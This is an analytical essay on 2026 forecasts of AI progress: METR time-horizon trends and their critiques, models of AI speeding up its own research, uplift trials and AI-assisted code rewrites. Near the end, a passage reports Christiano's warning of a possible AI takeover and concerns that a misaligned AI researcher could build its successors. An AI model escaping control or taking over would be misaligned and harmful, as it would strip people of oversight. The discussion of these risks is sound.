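In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revises a forecast from 14 January, which gave a median of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by December. Opus 4.6 had already solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours.

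METR was running out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with an updated set of tasks, and reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take humans far longer than any in the original set, and others test judgment, where models did worse than at coding.

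### A worked extrapolation

A skilled person works about 2,000 hours a year, the figure that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses when it extends METR's trend. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the number of doublings needed to reach a work-year is

log₂(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4

To get a date, a forecaster multiplies the number of doublings by the doubling time. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the starting point is 1 hour 10 minutes instead of 12 hours, and a work-year is 10.7 doublings away. The table assumes both horizons grow at the same rate, as they roughly have so far.

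| Doubling time | One-year horizon at 50% success | One-year horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 months: June 2030 | 75 months: May 2032 |
| 4 months | 30 months: August 2028 | 43 months: September 2029 |
| 3.6 months | 27 months: May 2028 | 39 months: May 2029 |

The date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point. At 3.6 months per doubling, starting from the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval (5.3 hours) gives September 2028, and starting from the top (66 hours) gives August 2027, a difference of 13 months. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven moves the date by 25 months. The original forecast of a one-month horizon now looks too cautious, because even at a doubling every seven months, the line from Opus 4.6 reaches 167 hours in about May 2028, before the earliest date in the 2025 paper.

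Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds one to two years, but METR's method probably exaggerates the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a model in which an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of work that a task would take a human. Under that model, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be about 20%, and for Opus 4.6 it is about 10%.

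The logistic curve is partly responsible. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take humans only a few minutes, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. As a test, METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved the model's results.

The right success rate depends on what happens when the AI fails. If someone can check the result quickly, an AI that succeeds half the time is useful, because they can run it again. In a January 2026 METR post on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa noted that some tasks are worth automating only above 98% reliability, particularly those where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Extrapolating time horizons can't predict when AI will reach that level, because nobody has measured a time horizon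 at that level to start from.

### Are the tasks realistic?

*Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, published in Transformer in early 2026, is the best-known critique of the measure. One of the main complaints is that the tasks are unlike real work. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a computer can check the answers. Most jobs involve other people, unstated requirements and results that take judgment to assess. AI companies can also train models on automatically graded tasks, so models may improve faster on these tasks than on others.

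METR accepts much of this. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. Later METR work found that horizons grew exponentially in other fields too. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

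Witkin does not think the other fields count as separate evidence. In a reply to critics on Transformer, Witkin argued that annotators had guessed many of the human times in those benchmarks, that the tasks were no more realistic, and that AI companies were tuning their models for all of the benchmarks. If so, the same error could produce the same trend in every field.

Data from real work would be more informative than another benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. Naam estimated each model's horizon from an index of its benchmark scores. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

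A constant 33-fold gap would amount to five doublings, or 18 months at the recent rate, so it would matter less than it seems. Part of the gap may also reflect whose times are used, since experienced staff work much faster than METR's testers. Critics of Naam's comparison add that the index may be a poor guide to time horizons, that some of the tasks people gave the AI may have been impossible, and that Anthropic's models, which are missing from the data, may be well ahead.

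Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend between June and October 2026. This casts more doubt on the extrapolation than the first finding. If the slower growth continues, the gap will keep widening, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast dates won't correct them. Four months at one company is a short record, but it is evidence about the tasks forecasters care about.

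### Who are the human testers?

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take 12 hours for the kind of person METR hired to test them. Most of these testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they had not seen the code for a task before starting it. There were also few testers for such a widely used measure. On the two sets of longer tasks in the 2025 paper, METR had 558 human attempts, of which 286 succeeded.

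Time horizons depend heavily on how well the human testers know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on some of METR's own programming jobs. At that ratio, the 12 hours of newcomer's work that Opus 4.6 can complete would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. METR therefore advises readers to imagine a new hire or a freelancer doing the tasks. That comparison is fair for a company deciding whether to hire a contractor, but too generous to the AI for forecasts about when it will outperform the best researchers on projects they know well. At the recent rate of progress, correcting for this would delay the date when AI reaches a given horizon by 8 to 15 months.

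METR also ignores testers' failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. If half the people who try a task give up after ten hours, the average time of those who finished underestimates the task's length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

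### Noise at long durations

The measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks, which is where the extrapolation begins. In a study of its modelling choices, METR estimated that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks rated longest probably include some whose lengths were overestimated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, though METR considers the correction very uncertain.

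A few tasks can also change the estimate substantially. Without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop reflects noise in the estimate.

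These errors change the level of the line much more than its slope. In late November 2026, ErnestScribbler checked this by replacing METR's fixed task lengths with uncertain ones. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the recent rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months.

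The check could not test for one possible bias. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, their times would make those tasks look too short, and growth would be faster than measured. Growth would be slower than measured if researchers overestimated the length of long tasks that nobody had timed, and some of the apparent acceleration in 2025 would not be real.

### Are all doublings equally hard?

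Extrapolating the line assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption with the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. They applied item-response theory, the statistical method behind many school tests, to estimate each task's difficulty for AI from which AIs completed it. They then compared that difficulty with the time the task takes a human.

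Task length and difficulty mostly rise together, but difficulty hardly changes between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30. An AI that can do a three-minute task therefore needs to improve only slightly to do a 30-minute one, while going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder. Several models released after GPT-4 had horizons between two and 30 minutes, so their horizons are particularly uncertain, and jumps across this range overstate how much the models improved.

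Steady exponential growth still describes the past well. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the AIs' underlying ability instead of their horizons, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's graph. But the tasks they studied end at 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. Another stretch where difficulty barely rises would let AI progress quickly from week-long tasks to ones that take several months, while a steep rise would slow it down.

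Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models to the version 1.1 data and found that they fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts. To illustrate, suppose the next doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, AI reaches a one-year horizon in 30 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 22 months, and if each takes 10% more, it takes 41.

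Kwa sees a good argument that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that could do everything humans can would have no limit on the length of tasks it could complete. This argument does not establish when that faster growth will begin. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the assumption about how the doublings speed up can move the forecast for the first automated coder (AC) from 2028 to 2050.

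### What would a one-year horizon mean?

Most year-long human projects involve colleagues, changing goals and feedback from a manager, but METR's original tasks include none of these. Kwa says the tasks cannot be used to determine whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person working on a three-year project with the usual supervision, or could do the whole project alone. Combining separate short tasks would not produce a long one, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

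For some kinds of work, the measured horizon may even be too short. Cotra pointed out that by March 2026 AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, imperfectly, although each would take a human weeks or months. The instructions for such projects are unusually complete, and existing programs show what the result should do. An AI could therefore have a horizon of a year on well-specified software but only a few hours on deciding what to build. A company with such an AI might no longer need human programmers but still depend on human researchers, so the extrapolation gives a better date for an AC than for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

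### Two readings that can now be tested

In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research judged that progress on METR's tasks had sped up somewhat, but not dramatically. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Under an earlier argument, a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning might have produced an eight-hour horizon by that August, but this had not happened.

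That reading has held up fairly well. On the version 1.1 tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, so 12 hours was 1.75 doublings away. The best model would have reached 12 hours at the end of March 2026 if horizons doubled every 135 days, and in August if they doubled every 210 days. Opus 4.6 reached it in early February. Greenblatt was right that growth had sped up and slightly underestimated by how much, though the measurement error in a single horizon is larger than the gap between his forecast and the result.

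In February 2026, a forecaster who estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year predicted that this growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computation. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months is also almost exactly tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by then.

However, a growth rate fitted to several years of models would be slow to reflect a change. OpenAI's pretraining also began to improve much faster in early 2026, which could have made up for smaller gains from reinforcement learning. The prediction's deadline is the end of 2027, so it could still come true.

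## Forecasting models in which AI speeds up AI research

Extending a trend in time horizons assumes that whatever drove the trend will keep growing at the same pace. AI companies now use AI in their own research, which could change that pace. If AI helps a company do more research, the company builds better AI sooner, which increases its research output again. Forecasters call this loop recursive self-improvement. It could keep accelerating progress, or it could give a modest boost and fade.

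### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Economists have a standard equation for growth that comes from research, and several AI forecasting models adapt it:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ / *A*^β

*A* is the quality of AI software, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of computation. *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If it is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

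While humans do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, *R* grows with *A*. If *R* stays proportional to *A* and the company gets no new chips, *A*'s growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β), and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

For example, suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If λ exceeds β by 0.5, the next two doublings take 8.5 and 6 months, and software becomes 64 times better in three years. If λ is 0.5 less than β, the next two take 17 and 24 months, and the same 64-fold improvement takes almost 17 years. In the accelerating case, software becomes infinitely good after 41 months under the equation, so modellers have to add a limit to its quality.

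Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, built this loop into the Full Takeoff Model, the 2023 successor to Cotra's model. It splits AI research into many tasks and estimates how much effective compute separates AI that can do 20% of them from AI that can do them all. As AI takes over more tasks, research effort rises and software improves faster. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's own settings put AGI at about 2040, and GATE, a similar model from the research group Epoch AI, puts it at 2034.

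### Why faster researchers speed up progress by less

If a company's engineers work ten times as fast, its progress speeds up by less than ten times, because researchers can answer many questions only by training models, and the company has a limited number of chips. If a project spends half its time on people's work and half on waiting for experiments, making the people ten times as fast makes the project only 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8 times as fast, and speeding them up further could never more than double the project's original speed.

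That example is too strict, since researchers with more time can design better experiments or find questions that need less computation. Many models therefore let labour partly replace computation. The table below assumes that research effort grows with the square root of labour when computation for experiments is fixed. It also takes into account that AI assistance does not immediately speed up the progress that comes from more computation. Algorithms supply about 46% of progress at the growth rates given earlier for effective compute (3.6-fold a year from computation and 3.0-fold from algorithms).

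| Speed-up of research labour | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

The square root is only an illustration, and a different exponent would change every row. But under any assumption of this kind, a small speed-up in overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work.

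### The model behind *AI 2027*

The timeline model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder. This is an AI as productive as a company's whole coding staff would be if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast, and there were 30 copies of each. It is a somewhat more demanding milestone than an automated coder (AC).

The simpler of the model's two methods started from METR's time horizons at 80% success. The best horizon was then 15 minutes, and the forecasters estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years and another forecaster chose six weeks. They gave about 40% probability to steady exponential growth and about 40% to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The time needed for *n* doublings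 on the faster curve is

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks toward zero and the total approaches 45 months. So the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, whatever the starting point.

This makes the required horizon matter much less than it should. If a working year is 2,000 hours, a 15-minute horizon must double about 10 times to reach six weeks of work and about 16 times to reach ten years. Under steady exponential growth, AI reaches these two thresholds 28 months apart. On the faster curve, it reaches them only eight months apart, after 29 and 37 months.

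The model then moved these dates earlier to account for AI speeding up research in the meantime. With Lifland's best guesses for every setting, it gave January 2027 on the faster curve and September 2028 under exponential growth.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model and its code, focusing mainly on the faster curve. The forecasters had treated the 10% figure as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. A Reddit user had rerun the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026.

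titotal found the arguments for the curve weak. One was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this for humans and doubted it more for language models, which have many more examples of short tasks to learn from. Another was the argument that time horizons must eventually become unlimited, but the forecasters themselves were unsure of it. titotal also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well, but one became infinite by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

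The formula for AI's effect on research also looked wrong when titotal ran it backwards. It implied that AI progress had become 66% faster since 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI assistance had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication and accepted some of it. He agreed to drop one of the arguments for the curve, and his revised model let the 10% figure vary. He also agreed that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not represent the model's actual simulations. But he still disagreed with titotal about how the forecast should be made. The forecasters had defended the model by saying they preferred their other method, which depended less on the curve. That method started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning research. titotal considered it worse, because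 the forecasters had fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores but then entered their own dates into the simulation. Lifland replied that the fitted curve had informed those dates.

The critique was right about the effect of AI on research, as the authors' next model showed, but the shape of the curve is harder to judge. METR's 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 1 hour 10 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. Exponential growth at the model's rate would have produced that increase in ten months, and the faster curve in a little over nine. Actual growth was slower than both, and it is too early to tell which curve fits better.

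### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the future into three stages.

The first stage ends with an AC. A forecaster extends METR's trend to the horizon an AC would need and estimates how much effective compute AI will have by then. The model then calculates when companies will reach that amount. Shortages of chips, money or staff push the date back, and AI's help with research brings it forward.

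The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Once AI does all the coding, research taste is the main skill it still has to master. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the first automated coder's (AC's) taste is, and how quickly that taste improves.

In the third stage, AI does all the research. Progress could then accelerate through better taste alone, with no extra computation, depending on how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one, how fast AI's taste improves and how fast ideas get harder to find. In the median case, each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone would not sustain acceleration. But doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they do so at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* model, where each took about 0.7 times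 as long as the one before. New chips can keep progress going even when better taste alone can't, which makes the model's outcomes less all-or-nothing than those of its predecessor.

With Lifland's best guesses, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Lifland and his coauthors attribute about two of the five years to AI speeding up research less before that milestone. In the old model, doubling the speed of research made software improve twice as fast forever, even though new ideas get harder to find. The old model also overestimated how much AI would help in the meantime, and a bug caused about half of that error. Revised settings, mostly for time horizons, added another year. Slower projected growth in chips and staff added one more, as did counting the computation that experiments need.

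Both forecasters then adjusted the results using their own judgment. Lifland moved the AC date from late 2030 to mid-2032 because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and feared a shortage of training data. He gave AI a 30% chance of going from an AC to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance of doing so within three. Kokotajlo added a year to the model's dates, making them 2030 for an AC and 2031 for an SAR, although he felt intuitively that an AC was less than five years away.

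Kokotajlo was also nervous about depending so much on METR's trend. He did not know whether an AC would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. The two are about ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years at four months per doubling. He thought it would be much better to extrapolate from a record of how much AI speeds up programmers, if anyone had the data.

### Extrapolating uplift

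By August 2026 the group considered the data good enough to try. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple forecast based on uplift. An AI that makes no difference has an uplift of 1, so the gain from AI is uplift minus one, and they assume that this gain grows exponentially:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

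Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift was 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the arrival of an AC in May 2028. The other rows show how the date changes when one of these numbers changes.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
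|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |

The threshold matters much less here than for time horizons. Setting it at an uplift of 32, the median in the full model, delays the AC by less than four months. The forecast is more sensitive to present uplift, which is hard to measure. A survey of Anthropic's staff gives an uplift of 4, while the top of the range in a METR experiment is 1.2. The dates forecast from these two values are 20 months apart.

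The group also tried extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue. They were surprised that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for an AC, and found this somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the settings for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have favoured settings that confirmed their existing views.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The authors' median dates for an AC moved earlier twice between January and August.

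| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mainly from faster growth in time horizons. The AI Futures Project adopted METR's version 1.1 and added results from newer models, including Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. A one-year horizon is 10.7 doublings beyond Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, so Kokotajlo's change would bring the date forward by 16 months even if AI never sped up research.

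Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an AC would need from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. At four months per doubling, this brings the forecast forward another six months. Opus 4.6 therefore affected the forecast in two ways, as evidence for a steeper trend and as a reason to lower the threshold. The lower threshold may well be right, but it rests on Kokotajlo's judgment rather than on METR's measurements.

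In August the forecasters still disagreed widely about when an AC would arrive. Halstead's median was January 2029, between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an AC by April 2030, while Lifland's forecast did not reach 90% until October 2070.

### The November 2026 forecast

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all expected an SAR to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI development. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given an SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

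The main reason was a METR assessment of Anthropic, published five days earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their figure fits a calculation that multiplies the effects of AI and other causes, with AI contributing 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 of a twofold speedup. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top.

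A 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress implies much more help from AI than the uplift of 2 that Kokotajlo had assumed in August, which applied to researchers' work. Under the square-root assumption above, an uplift of 2 across all research labour speeds up overall progress only 1.2-fold, and a 1.7-fold acceleration requires researchers to work about six times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive, the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7-fold by November had been less than 4%.

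The group then estimated the arrival of an SAR in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth of uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth of uplift per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
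| Davidson's simple model, assuming software alone can sustain acceleration | During 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of the simple extrapolations ignore further help from AI, so their dates could be too late. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the mid-2028 date too early. The dates agree partly because the methods share evidence, much of it from one company, so they would all be wrong if METR's estimate or Anthropic's data were misleading.

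The February 2027 date needs the most caution because the model behind it may be wrong. The model gave less than a 4% chance to something that then appeared to happen. If it is wrong, the few simulations that match METR's estimate may do so for the wrong reasons. Keeping only those simulations is a reasonable way to update the forecast if the model is sound and the group just chose poor settings. Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May, gives a later date because it implies slower growth than in most of those simulations.

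Lifland and colleagues checked both the model's settings and its structure for the source of their error but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations involves coding by AI that falls just short of an automated coder (AC). Their other calculations suggest that uplift has recently grown by a larger factor with each point of AI capability, so AI may become very useful to researchers some time before it can replace a coding staff. If so, a large uplift today is weaker evidence that full automation is near.

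### How others read the same evidence

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, also thinks AI is greatly accelerating AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes the feedback will keep strengthening, which is the point in dispute.

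Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this as a separate question from how soon AI will automate research. METR's findings persuaded Davidson that automation is much closer, but only moderately raised Davidson's estimate of the chance that progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. That depends on three links:

- Better AI has to provide more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before, because labour at Anthropic grew quickly while scores on the capability index rose by only about two years' worth of progress.
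- More labour has to produce more total research. Davidson's view of this link changed only slightly. Progress roughly doubled in speed although training computation did not grow any faster, which counts against the idea that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in computation. But a shortage of chips could still cap the acceleration at several times today's pace.
- More research has to produce better AI. This link looks a little stronger, since METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to faster progress in late 2025.

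Davidson argues that, unless hiring or computation for experiments also sped up, people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should conclude that research improves AI more easily than they thought. That would also make runaway progress more likely. But Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures Project and thinks it "could still go either way". Even if progress did not keep accelerating, it would become much faster after full automation.

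Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people overreacted to METR's report after ignoring months of similar statements from Anthropic and OpenAI. Naam is more sceptical, because the time horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario, measured at an 80% success rate, are more than 100 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data.

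### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano used to be known for arguing that AI's takeoff would be fairly gradual. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. His forecast was much more urgent in November 2026, when he gave three days of talks and an interview with Patel. He warned of a possible takeover within six to twelve months. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he also expects very rapid progress very soon, and he wants developers to pause until they are much better at aligning AI with human intentions and keeping it secure.

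The two positions are compatible. If takeoff is gradual, AI should noticeably speed up research before it can do all the research itself, and METR's assessment suggests that this speedup is now happening. The danger Christiano describes comes from AI's capabilities growing faster than developers' ability to control it. Lifland and colleagues share that concern. They think companies are not on track to align an SAR, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could lose control of its future during 2027 but considers it unlikely.

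Christiano described a takeover between May and November 2027 as possible, so if none happens, that would be little evidence that he was wrong. His prediction of very rapid progress is easier to test, because a year without further speedup in AI research would count against it.

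## Measured speed-ups for programmers and AI researchers

Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research requires comparing how fast people work with AI to how fast they would have worked without it. The easiest method is to ask them. Most programmers who use AI say it makes them faster, but their reports alone are weak evidence. They have to guess how long the same task would have taken without AI, and the guess can easily be wrong by more than the effect being measured.

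Other simple measures have different faults. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reviews several earlier studies. One found a 56% speed-up in writing a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of the AI's training data. Others found increases of 14–51% in lines of code or submitted changes on real projects, but AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, for example by writing longer code that does the same job.

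### The 2025 trial

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 to avoid these problems. It recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help improve. Their projects were large and mature, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code and 710 contributors. On average, the developers had worked on these projects for five years and made 1,500 changes. METR paid them $150 an hour.

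Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

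Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, AI could not improve the result by generating more tasks or smaller ones. And because the flip happened separately for every task, the researchers could compare each developer's work with AI to the same person's work without it. They defined the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted it for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. The last column of the table converts each change into an uplift, which is the time without AI divided by the time with it.

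| Estimate | Change in time | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Forecast by the developers before each task | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief after the study | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been tiny, but the data don't fit well with the large speed-ups predicted. After months of doing the same kind of work with and without AI, the developers still thought it had saved them a fifth of their time.

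Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the study that might explain the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence that five had contributed and evidence against six, while the other ten were unclear. Many of the contributing features were specific to the setting. The developers were experts working on code they already knew, with very high standards for changes, and only 44% had used Cursor before. The researchers warned that the result did not mean AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would not help in the same setting.

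The trial's measurement of AI's usefulness is now out of date, but the trial is still relevant to forecasts because it shows how far people can misjudge their own speed. The developers overestimated their uplift by a factor of 1.25 / 0.84 ≈ 1.5. If the staff of an AI company overestimated theirs by the same factor, a reported uplift of 4 would actually be 2.7. But there is no particular reason to expect the same factor for other people with better tools.

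### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These central estimates correspond to uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04.

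AI no longer appeared to slow people down, but both intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

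Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to two hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. If the developer withholds those four tasks from the experiment, it will show no saving.

METR therefore thinks its figures are probably a lower bound for these developers. The pay may have made the problem worse, since METR had cut it from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with the inconvenience. There were other difficulties too:

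- Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of these tasks.
- Some produced work of a different quality with AI, or wrote more tests and documentation, so the times did not compare identical results.

Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" about how much. The refusals to work without AI suggest that it helps developers in some way, since people rarely object so strongly to losing a tool that does nothing for them. But developers might refuse because they enjoy the work more with AI, as several participants said or implied, even if it doesn't make them faster.

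### Two large rewrites

In 2026, engineers described projects so large that the usual uncertainty about a programmer's speed hardly seemed to matter. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes one in which Jarred Sumner moved about 535,000 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. One engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude throughout.

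According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), GitHub rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer did most of the work with support from a team, and put the AI bill at about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team one or two years. On that estimate, the project finished 3.4 to 6.9 times as fast in calendar time and saved even more labour.

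These cases establish that one supervised AI can now produce a working program that would once have taken a team to write, at least when it is clear what the program should do and a computer can check the result. The Bun port covered almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than a person could read, so the engineer must have relied mostly on automated checks to find mistakes.

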